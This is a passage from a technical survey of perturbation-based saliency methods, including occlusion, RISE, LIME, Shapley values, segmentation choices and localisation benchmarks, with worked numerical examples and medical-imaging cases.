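Overlapping patches cover each pixel several times, so the program has to combine the results. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds the relative drop in probability to every pixel under the patch, so a patch that cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 to each. The program then divides the finished map by its total.

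Patch size also affects the map. A small patch may hide too little of an object to change the classifier's answer, and a large one hides the object together with its surroundings. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This recommendation is based on how the map looks, so it doesn't show which size best reflects the classifier.

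### When either part would do

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if patch A or patch B shows an object, and 0 otherwise. The photograph shows the object in both.

| Visible patches | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Suppose an image classifier outputs 1 if patch A or patch B is visible. Covering either patch alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives both patches a score of 0 and produces a blank map, even though the output depends only on these two patches.

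Real tasks have this structure. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) gives the example of an image that counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. If two cells are infected, an occlusion map from a perfect classifier would highlight neither.

Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it misses effects that appear only when several patches are hidden together. Hiding patches in combination solves this, but d patches have 2ᵈ combinations. The remaining methods differ mainly in which combinations they try and how they average the results.

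### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, tries combinations at random. It takes an image, a class and a number of masks N, and returns a value for every pixel:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and crop a 224 by 224 piece from it at a random offset. The result is a mask with values between 0 and 1.
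3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some areas and leaves others visible, and run the classifier.
4. After N masks, compute for each pixel

importance = (sum of probability × mask value at that pixel) / (N × average mask value)

The result estimates the average probability of the class when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, both standard networks, and ran the model once per mask. They chose a coarse grid because switching pixels on and off independently can change the output sharply through tiny changes in pixel values, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample.

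In one photograph from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 mistakenly detected a cow among several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the map shows only where the evidence for "cow" was.

RISE handles the two-patch classifier better than occlusion, but a high value in a RISE map means little until the reader compares it with the rest of the map. Suppose the image has a third patch, C, which shows an empty wall, and each patch is visible half the time. A and B each get 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is visible. But C still gets 0.75, because at least one of A and B is visible in three quarters of the masks.

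Covert and colleagues trace this to RISE ignoring the average output when a pixel is hidden. Subtracting that average would give A and B 0.5 each and C 0, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. Sampling adds further error, since C's estimate will rarely be exactly 0.75 in a finite run. Petsiuk and colleagues found that some of their maps had noisy backgrounds for this reason, especially where objects varied in size.

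### Learned masks

A program can also search for the mask that does the most damage. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, adjust a mask to minimise

λ × (area deleted) + probability of the class after deletion

λ sets the penalty for deleting more of the image. The output is a small region whose deletion stops the classifier from recognising the object. A reversed version of the method searches for the smallest region that alone keeps the probability high.

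The two versions give different maps for the two-patch classifier. If λ is low enough, the deletion version removes both A and B, since the output stays at 1 until both are removed. The preservation version keeps only one of them, and the objective doesn't determine which. A reader who sees only A in the preservation map might wrongly conclude that B was irrelevant.

Fong and Vedaldi used a mask of 28 by 28 cells, enlarged eightfold, and optimized it over 300 steps. That is far fewer steps than the thousands of classifier calls RISE needs, but each step also requires a backward pass. Although the paper has "black boxes" in its title, the method needs gradients, so it won't work on a classifier that returns only its outputs.

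The search can also find masks that change the network's output without hiding the object. In one early result, the mask had structured swirls around the rim of a cup, and in another it had sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by using a coarse mask and penalising abrupt changes in it. They also shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step, so that a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions would stop working.

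An advantage of the approach is that anybody can apply the finished mask and see how the classifier's output changes. In a photograph of a truck, blurring a box based on the learned mask greatly reduced the probability of "truck". Blurring the back bumper, which a rival method had highlighted, raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850. The search had selected the learned mask for lowering that probability, so the drop is unsurprising. The bumper result is more informative because it is evidence against the rival map however well the search worked.

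Sarpong and Commey describe a faster variant by Dabkowski and Gal, who trained a second network to predict good masks. This network produces a map almost instantly, but someone has to check it as well as the classifier.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the classifier with a simple formula that holds near one input. The gradient is also a local approximation, but it describes tiny changes to pixels, while LIME switches whole superpixels or words off. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the method. It takes an input, its division into d pieces, a number of samples N and a limit K on the length of the explanation:

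1. Represent the input as d switches, all on. Turning a switch off paints a superpixel grey or deletes a word.
2. Choose at random how many switches to leave on, and then which ones.
3. Build the altered input, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
4. Give the sample a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
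5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N samples.
6. Choose K pieces with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero.
7. Fit a linear formula to those K pieces by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The last step finds the numbers b that minimise

sum over samples of weight × (probability − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b_K z_K)²

where each z is 1 if its piece is on and 0 if it is off. The output is a list of up to K pieces with positive or negative attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for photographs.

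LIME calls the model N times, and how long this takes depends on the model. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared LIME with RISE, they ran LIME with 1,000 samples, the setting in its code.

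For the two-patch classifier, suppose LIME draws each of the four combinations once and weights them equally. The best linear formula is then 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. It divides the credit sensibly, but it predicts 1.25 for the full image, where the true output is 1, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the rule that either patch alone is enough.

The choice of σ, which sets the weights, can determine whether an important region appears in the map. If the full image has weight 1, the images with one patch off have weight 0.5 and the image with both off has weight 0.1, the attributions fall from 0.5 to 0.2 each. As the weight of the image with both patches off approaches zero, the attributions approach 0, the value that occlusion gives.

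Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain some classifier behaviour. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding superpixels will not reveal the reason, whichever ones are hidden. They suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the samples and showing users the result, which would expose some bad explanations.

### Why LIME can change between runs

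Running LIME twice on the same image can produce two different maps, because each run draws its own random samples. An image with 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ combinations of superpixels switched on or off, and each run samples a few thousand of them.

The two-patch classifier gives a small example of this effect. Suppose a run draws four samples, with all four combinations equally likely each time. The chance of never drawing the combination with both patches off is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. In such a run the output is always 1, so the fit gives both patches 0. A run that draws each combination once gives them 0.5 each, if the samples are weighted equally.

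Lasso can make small differences look large. When two superpixels have nearly equal influence and only one of the K places is left, a slight change in the samples can determine which one appears in the map. The superpixel boundaries also affect the map, even with the same random seed.

Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) describes it as known to be unstable. The weighting seems a weak defence, because if only a few samples fall near the original, the fit effectively rests on those few, which can make it less stable. More samples would help but require more model calls. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but an equally valid seed could give a different result.

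### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a joint project among its participants in 1953. To apply it to a classifier, start with every feature hidden and reveal them one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in output when it appears, and average that credit over every possible order. For the two-patch classifier there are only two orders:

| Order of appearance | Credit to A | Credit to B |
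|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The credits add up to the output of 1, which occlusion's two zeros do not. With d features, the general formula is

credit to i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible, and |S| is their number. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S appear before i.

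Shapley's formula is appealing because it is provably the only one that meets four conditions. Three are familiar from Integrated Gradients: completeness, equal credit for interchangeable features, and no credit for a feature that never changes the output. The fourth is that when two models are added together, their credits add too. Sarpong and Commey point out that Integrated Gradients is the continuous version of the same idea, known in economics as the Aumann-Shapley value. It raises all the features together from the baseline, whereas Shapley's rule switches them on one by one.

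The exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the d features, which takes 2ᵈ model calls. That is 1,048,576 calls for 20 regions and more than 500 trillion for a grid of 49 cells.

### SHAP and other shortcuts

One shortcut is to sample the orders. With 20 regions, each random order takes 19 new calls, plus two calls shared by all orders for the fully hidden and fully visible images. A hundred orders therefore take 1,902 calls. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

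Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a different route through LIME. Their framework, SHAP, stands for Shapley additive explanations. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, drops the Lasso step and replaces LIME's closeness weights. A sample with s of its d features visible gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s features from d) × s × (d − s) ]

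With four features, a combination has a weight of 1/4 if one or three features are visible and 1/8 if two are. The weight is infinite when none or all are visible, which forces the linear formula to match the classifier exactly in those two cases. Kernel SHAP gives an almost empty image as much weight as an almost complete one, whereas LIME gives it little. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting this regression to all the combinations gives the Shapley values. In practice Kernel SHAP samples the combinations, so its results can also vary between runs.

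Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. As a result, LIME can fail to match the model's output on the very input it explains, as the prediction of 1.25 shows. It can also violate what they call consistency, the requirement that a feature's attribution never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much with every combination of the other features. A defender of LIME could answer that it aims to describe the classifier near the input, and that an almost empty image is far from the input.

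Other shortcuts are faster but less general. Deep SHAP passes DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network, so it needs access to the model's internals. h-Shap, by Teneggi and colleagues, cuts the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values with 2⁴ = 16 calls. It discards any quadrant with a value of zero and repeats the process on the rest until the pieces reach a chosen size. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a single relevant pixel, this takes at most 160 calls.

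h-Shap is guaranteed to return exact Shapley values for classifiers like the one for infected cells, where a single positive part makes the whole image positive. It can miss an object that straddles two quadrants if neither half is recognisable alone, because it examines the inside of each quadrant with the rest of the image hidden.

### What to put in the gap

A standard image classifier cannot represent a pixel as missing, so a method that removes part of an image must fill the gap with other values, such as a black square. Images altered this way rarely occur in the training data. If covering a dog's face lowers the probability of "dog", the classifier may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image, and the drop alone doesn't show which. This is the central difficulty for every method that removes parts of the input, and it also affects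 evaluations that score saliency maps by deleting the highlighted pixels.

A filler can add evidence that was not in the original input. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a program reveals an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, the classifier may answer "balloon".

| Filler | Example of use | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | RISE | Black is not evidence for any class | Dark objects, artificial edges |
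| Grey | LIME | Grey is not evidence for any class | Grey objects, artificial edges |
| Blur | Learned masks | The evidence is in fine detail | Large, smooth shapes survive |
| Values from other training images | Kernel SHAP | The hidden part is independent of the visible part | Impossible combinations |
| Generated content | FIDO-CA | A generative model knows what could plausibly be there | The model may redraw what the mask hid |

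Blur caused fewer artefacts than a constant colour or random noise in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments because it avoids the hard edges of a black or grey patch. But it does not remove all the information in a region. Covert and colleagues note that a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain. Petsiuk and colleagues found that when the blurred region is small, a good classifier can often work out the missing detail from the surroundings and from what the blur leaves behind. An important region can then look unimportant because the classifier can still use the information in it.

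Filling the removed region with generated content keeps the altered image realistic, but this method has a weakness when parts of an image tend to occur together. Suppose X-rays come equally often from two hospitals, each with its own marker letter and border style. A classifier uses only the letter, and outputs 1 for the first hospital's letter and 0 for the second's. The image being explained comes from the first hospital.

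If a program hides the letter and has a generative model fill the gap, it will use the border to redraw the same letter. The classifier's output stays at 1, so occlusion gives the letter no credit. Shapley values with this filler do better, but they give 0.25 each to the letter and the border, even though the classifier ignores the border. Filling the gap from randomly chosen X-rays gives 0.5 to the letter and 0 to the border. This result is faithful to the classifier, but it relies on X-rays that combine one hospital's letter with the other's border, which never occur in reality.

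Statisticians disagree about how to replace removed features. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour choosing replacements independently of the remaining features for almost every purpose, because choosing replacements that fit those features confuses association with causation. For risk management, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer replacements that fit, because independent ones test a model on inputs it will never receive. Covert and colleagues also prefer replacements that fit, and argue that only these are consistent with the ordinary rules of probability.

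Part of the dispute is over what to measure. Using a filler that fits its surroundings measures how much information a feature adds about the output, and the border carries information about the letter. Independent replacement measures what the classifier responds to, which is closer to what "faithful" means. However, it is only as reliable as the classifier's behaviour on strange images, which is a serious concern for a deep network. The uniqueness theorem does not settle the dispute, because it determines how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen a filler.

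Another option is to train a model to treat blank areas as missing. Covert and colleagues describe methods that do this, some of which use a second model to approximate the first when features are absent. Blank areas are then familiar from training, but the map describes the specially trained model, which may not use the same evidence as the one already in use. For an existing classifier, a precaution that takes less work is to repeat the map with several fillers. A region that stands out under black, blur and generated content is better supported than one that stands out under black alone, because the fillers tend to fail in different ways.

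## Explaining an image by segments

LIME, Kernel SHAP and h-Shap hide pieces of an image, so the image must first be divided into pieces. A segmentation algorithm usually does this. Its settings get little attention but deserve more, because the boundaries between pieces limit what the finished map can show.

### How superpixel algorithms group pixels

A superpixel algorithm groups neighbouring pixels that look alike. It doesn't use the classifier or any information about what the picture shows. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes four algorithms that can produce the segments for LIME.

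| Algorithm | How it forms a group | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | Merges neighbouring groups when the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them | Very uneven sizes and shapes |
| Quickshift (LIME's default) | Links each pixel to a nearby one where similar pixels are denser, until the links reach a peak | No direct control over number or size |
| SLIC | Assigns each pixel to the nearest of k centres, by colour and position | Compact, similar sizes |
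| Compact Watershed | Floods the image from chosen starting points, with edges acting as ridges | Small, very even |

SLIC shows how much can depend on one setting. For an image of N pixels, it starts with k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart. The distance from a pixel to a centre combines the difference in colour, d_c, with the distance across the image, d_s:

D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m² )

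Each pixel joins its nearest centre, each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat until the centres stop moving. The constant m sets how much position counts relative to colour.

With 100 centres on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, S is 22.4. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a dog's ear lies 5 pixels from a centre on the sofa, with a colour difference of 20, and 20 pixels from a centre on the dog, with a colour difference of 5. If m is 10, the pixel's combined distance is 20.1 to the sofa centre and 10.2 to the dog centre, so it joins the dog's segment. If m is 40, the distances are 21.9 and 36.1, and it joins the sofa's segment.

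### Ranking regions with XRAI

XRAI uses regions without hiding them. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, start from a pixel map made with Integrated Gradients and add it up region by region:

1. Segment the image six times with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, from fine to coarse. Drop regions under 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels, so that they include their own edges.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, and combine the two maps.
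3. For each region, add up the attributions of the pixels not yet selected and divide by the number of those pixels.
4. Select the region with the highest result. Repeat until the selected regions cover the image.

The method ranks segments by the order in which it selects them. Because the six segmentations overlap, the result depends less on any single set of boundaries. With two baselines, a black cat and the white wall behind it can both receive credit.

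Suppose a dog's head covers 400 pixels with attributions that total 40, or 0.1 per pixel. A larger region covers the whole dog, with 2,000 pixels and a total of 100, or 0.05 per pixel. XRAI selects the head first because it ranks regions by attribution per pixel. The rest of the dog then adds 60 over 1,600 new pixels, or 0.0375 per pixel, so it ranks lower despite its larger total. Without the division by area, XRAI would nearly always select large regions first.

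Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that attributions summed over a region are more reliable than attributions to single pixels. They generated random functions of two pixels, all peaking at the same input, where changing either pixel would flip the answer. Integrated Gradients sometimes attributed nothing to one of the pixels, but the two attributions always summed to 1. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because completeness fixes the total for the whole image, and here the two pixels are the whole image. In a photograph, attribution can still shift from one region to another.

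XRAI scored 0.836 (1 is perfect) when compared with human outlines of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grad-CAM scored 0.742, and the Integrated Gradients map that XRAI builds on scored 0.729. Kapishnikov and colleagues also blurred each photograph, sharpened the highlighted parts again and measured how far the classifier's probability for the class recovered. XRAI and Grad-CAM scored about the same on this test, at 0.749 and 0.760 for one network and 0.720 and 0.703 for another. So XRAI's advantage over Grad-CAM is mostly in matching the shapes of objects.

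### Object-level regions

Superpixels tend to cut an object into pieces, and *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one superpixel can also contain parts of different objects. Newer methods therefore take their regions from models such as Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any photograph. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes one such method, Explain Any Concept, which computes Shapley values for these regions.

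*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses Segment Anything to produce the image regions that LIME scores. Its program places a 32 by 32 grid of points on the image, and Segment Anything outlines what lies at each point. The program drops regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges overlapping ones in a tree, so that the region for a car contains those for its doors and windscreen. LIME scores the large regions, and a user who wants more detail can split the most important ones into parts and score those.

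Knab and colleagues compared this with four older algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs. They set each algorithm to produce a similar number of regions (about 21 on average). Each explanation consisted of at most three regions.

| Regions from | Answer changed when the highlighted regions were removed | Answer stayed when only they remained |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
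| SLIC | 39 | 74 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 |

The large difference is in the middle column, probably because removing three superpixels leaves much of the dog in place, while removing one object-level region takes out all of it. *Less is More* (2025) found a similar effect when a program reveals an image piece by piece. Superpixels split the relevant evidence, so the classifier needs more of them before it responds. Neither result shows which part of the dog mattered, and coarse regions make that harder to investigate.

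Knab and colleagues also had 87 people rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations made with Segment Anything averaged 4.16, and those made with Felzenszwalb, the next best, averaged 3.25. These ratings measure plausibility, because a highlight that follows the outline of a dog will look sensible to almost anyone, whatever parts of the image the classifier used. Knab and colleagues warn that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works.

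Better regions don't help with the choice of filler either. *LCE* (2024), which explains a classifier of tumours in ultrasound images, describes a case where the classifier gives a completely black image a 96% probability of being benign. With black as the filler, if the real image scored 98%, the total credit for all its regions would be only 0.02, however clearly they showed a benign tumour.

### When only the segmentation changes

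Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, changed only the regions, keeping the classifier and LIME's other settings fixed. Their classifier sorts scanned pages into 16 types, and they explained its answers on invoices, budgets and forms. For each segmentation, they ran LIME repeatedly and measured how closely the runs agreed on the ranking of regions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

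| Regions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Boxes around text, from character-recognition software | 0.93 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 cells | 0.98 |
| Text boxes plus a grid of 30 by 10 cells | 0.62 |

The stability of LIME's explanations depends largely on the number of regions. LIME estimates one coefficient per region, and with a few thousand samples it can estimate 16 coefficients more precisely than several hundred. An explanation can therefore be stable simply because its regions are large, even if it reveals little.

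More seriously, SLIC can hide a shortcut that classifiers use. Many pages in this collection carry an identification code that differs by document type, and earlier work had shown that classifiers rely on it. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with blank paper, and a developer reading the SLIC maps would probably miss it. Counting only pages where the text boxes had already found the code favours text boxes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in rank.

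Medical images show the same dependence. In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) used four algorithms to divide images of blood cells and skin lesions into about 100 segments each. They first tested LIME's usual explanation, the five segments with the highest weights, by blacking out the rest of the image. This changed the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 for 76% to 80% of the blood-cell images, depending on the algorithm.

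That doesn't make LIME's weights wrong, since a segment can contribute without being enough by itself. It does mean that a reader should not take five bright segments for the whole of the evidence. Chowdhury and Dubey therefore built a search program that looks for many different sets of segments, some small and some better at preserving the classifier's confidence. For one skin cancer, which the classifier recognised with a confidence of 0.99, it found these:

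| Segments kept | Confidence | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 | Mainly the centre of the lesion |
| 22% | 0.20 | Some new regions added, some dropped |
| 36% | 0.69 | Also surrounding skin and the image border |

The classifier evidently responds to more than the lesion, though blacking out most of a photograph may itself affect its output. In 38 of the 50 skin images, the classifier predicted a common mole, and its confidence stayed almost as high with about 1% of the image visible. The network may classify nearly black pictures as moles.

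The trade-off between size and confidence also changed with the segmentation. Watershed and Felzenszwalb seemed to need fewer segments than SLIC, but their segments vary more in size. In Chowdhury and Dubey's examples, the explanations with fewer segments covered more of the image. Explanations with the same number of segments can also cover very different amounts of the image.

*Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) tested many combinations of mask sampling, segmentation, smoothing and attribution formula. Segmentation and smoothing affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of explanation method did. Anyone who reports a LIME or SHAP map of an image should therefore name the segmentation as well as the method.

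### Segmentation as a step a person can check

In all these methods, the classifier works on raw pixels and the segments are added afterwards. A designer can instead segment the image first and give the classifier only the segmentation. The best-known example is the eye-scan system in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). It reads optical coherence tomography, a three-dimensional scan of the retina made with light. One network turns the scan into several possible tissue maps. From those maps, a second network predicts probabilities for each diagnosis and for how urgently the patient needs a referral. De Fauw and colleagues report that the system performed as well as experts or better.

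The tissue map is the second network's only input, so a clinician can see the evidence behind the diagnosis. The clinician can compare the map with the scan and check whether the first network has labeled a shadow as fluid. A mark left by a particular scanner can affect the diagnosis only if it changes the map. Where the scan is ambiguous, the different versions of the map show which labels are uncertain. The design also made it much quicker to adapt the system to another type of scanner. This is to be expected, because a new scanner changes how tissue looks in the scan but not what the labels on the map mean.

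This is a stronger guarantee than a saliency map offers, but it covers only what the second network could have used. Suppose one version of that network judges urgency by the amount of fluid, and another by the thickness of the retina. Fluid thickens the retina, so the two would usually agree, and the clinician would see the same tissue map in both cases. A clinician who notices fluid on the map will assume the network relied on it, even if the network relied on thickness.

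A developer could tell the two versions apart by relabelling the fluid as ordinary tissue, keeping the thickness the same, and running the second network again. This is occlusion with a better filler, because the edited map is closer to a realistic input than a photograph with a grey square in it is.

The segmentation map can also contain shortcuts. If the first network draws slightly ragged boundaries on scans from one clinic, and that clinic treats sicker patients, the second network can learn to associate ragged boundaries with disease. The boundaries would be visible in the map, but hardly anyone would recognise that the second network was using their raggedness as evidence.

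A segmentation map leaves out part of the image's information. The system in *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images* outlines one feature, the zone without blood vessels at the centre of the retina, and classifies the eye from that zone. Its outlines were excellent, and they separated healthy eyes from diseased ones perfectly (an AUC of 100%, where 50% is chance). The AUC fell to between 82% and 87% when the system had to distinguish healthy eyes and two stages of the disease. The zone may not hold enough information about the stage, in which case better outlines would not help. But a segmentation step doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *iERM*, a two-stage system that grades a membrane growing on the retina, did better than a single network on its own test images and on two outside collections.

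Recent systems try to open up the second stage as well:

- *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) finds segments that match named concepts and gives each a score for every class. The prediction is a weighted combination of those scores, so a segment with a score of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the class.
- *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025) sorts the features of a microscope slide by the type of tissue they come from. It averages over the types and applies a linear classifier, which makes it possible to colour each type by its contribution to a cancer diagnosis.

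In both, a reader can see how much each region counted, which De Fauw's tissue map doesn't show. But both lose part of what made that map trustworthy, because their classifiers receive features that a network computed from the original pixels, and these can carry traces of the stain or the scanner. When "tumour" is marked as important, a pathologist can therefore see where the evidence was, but not what about the tumour counted.

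There is little evidence on what clinicians think of such systems. The closest is a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which compares types of explanation rather than one-stage and two-stage designs. In several studies, explanations based on named concepts or similar cases were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Highlighted regions were associated mainly with better opinions. A tissue map resembles a concept-based explanation because it labels things that clinicians already have names for, but this resemblance doesn't show how clinicians would rate one. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence as a whole methodologically fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

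### Human outlines as a yardstick

People can also draw the segments. If a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung, researchers can score how well a saliency map matches the outline.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two regions of 100 pixels each share 50, they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150 pixels, so their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. This is below the commonly required minimum of 0.5, even though half of each region lies inside the other. A saliency map has no outline, so computing its IoU also requires choosing a brightness threshold to decide which pixels belong to the region.

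The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of the map. The map scores a hit if that pixel falls inside the human-marked region, and the final score is the share of images with a hit. A 25-pixel highlight in the middle of a 100-pixel lesion counts as a hit but has an IoU of only 0.25.

The best-known medical use of this measure is the chest X-ray benchmark of Saporta and colleagues (2022). According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, they tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions and compared the results with radiologists' performance. All seven did worse than the radiologists, whichever diagnostic model they explained. The researchers concluded that the maps were not ready for validating individual clinical decisions.

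They suspected that low resolution was part of the problem. The heatmaps had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide. If a highlight fills one cell and the abnormality inside it is 60 pixels wide, the IoU cannot exceed 60²/143², or about 0.18, even when the method has found the right place.

The radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, while a saliency map is supposed to show what the classifier used. For the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers, a faithful map of that reliance would have an IoU of 0 and fail the pointing game. A fixed pair of blobs placed over every patient's lungs would score better, even though it uses no information about the classifier. A faithful map of any classifier that uses the background should score badly on these measures.

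A low score therefore has at least three possible causes: the classifier used something else, the method misreported what it used, or the map was too coarse. The benchmark cannot separate these causes, so it doesn't establish that the maps were unfaithful. It does support the warning that clinicians should not use these maps to find disease, since all three causes misplace the highlight.

Later work found the same pattern with newer models. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The best method drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 15% of cases on one collection of paintings and 30% on another. Lowering the requirement to 0.3 raised these figures to 29% and 52%. On the first collection, the best method met this lower requirement for 66% of large objects and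 9% of small ones. Schneider chose the best brightness threshold for each method, so these results are somewhat generous.

Localisation scores can measure the segmentation instead of the explanation. Schallner and colleagues applied LIME to a malaria detector and compared LIME's top segment with a hand-marked parasite in 85 images. With the same detector throughout, the average IoU was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift settings, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift and 0.98 with tuned Compact Watershed. They had tuned the segmentation algorithms to maximise this overlap, so the improvement shows that well-fitted segments match human marks, but it is little evidence of what the detector used.

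One alternative does without outlines. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build on an earlier test that joins four photographs into a 2-by-2 mosaic. Two show the class in question and two show other classes. The basic score is

precision = positive attribution on the two target photographs / positive attribution on the whole mosaic

If 60 of 80 units of attribution fall on the target photographs, the precision is 0.75, and a map that spread its attribution evenly would get 0.5. Because the entire target photograph counts as correct, the map for a husky classifier that relies on snow isn't penalized for highlighting the snow behind the husky. It can be penalized if one of the other photographs also contains snow. The test assumes that evidence for a class lies mainly in pictures of that class, which may be false when the classifier relies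 on a shortcut.

The other photographs are also useful because localisation is too easy in a picture with a single prominent object. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that maps for models like CLIP often highlight a dog when the text is "cat". Such a map would score a hit in the pointing game for "dog", even though it would be almost the same if the text named any other animal.

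CLIP represents each text as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and related words point in similar directions. For methods that are linear in the text, the "cat" map equals the "dog" map times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, plus a remainder specific to "cat". Across all pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, that cosine averages 0.59 and is never zero, so the "cat" map always includes some of the "dog" map.

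Bilgiç and colleagues call this a hallucination and remove the shared part before drawing the map. The original map is arguably faithful, because the "cat" score of a dog photograph comes largely from the dog. The corrected map answers the contrastive question of what suggests a cat rather than a dog.

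## Highlighting words in text

Saliency methods for text follow the same ideas as those for images, but a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness, because a vocabulary consists of separate tokens. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so for text they have to measure the effect of changing the numbers that represent a word.

### One score per token

A text model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A backward pass then gives one gradient for each of those numbers. A single dimension of an embedding means nothing to a person, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, so a program has to collapse the gradients into one score per token. Researchers do this in several ways. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with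 gradients of (0.3, 0.8, −0.4):

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (L1) | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Length of the gradient (L2) | √(0.09 + 0.64 + 0.16) | 0.94 |
| Mean gradient | (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4) / 3 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.2 | −0.4 |

The token counts for the class under the third rule and against it under the fourth. The two lengths have no sign. The L2 length gives the fastest rate at which the score could change as the vector moves, but moving in the direction of fastest change rarely leads to another word. The mean gradient describes the effect of adding the same small amount to every number in the vector, a change with no obvious meaning. Gradient times input estimates what the vector contributes compared with a vector of zeros, so its sign is the easiest to interpret.

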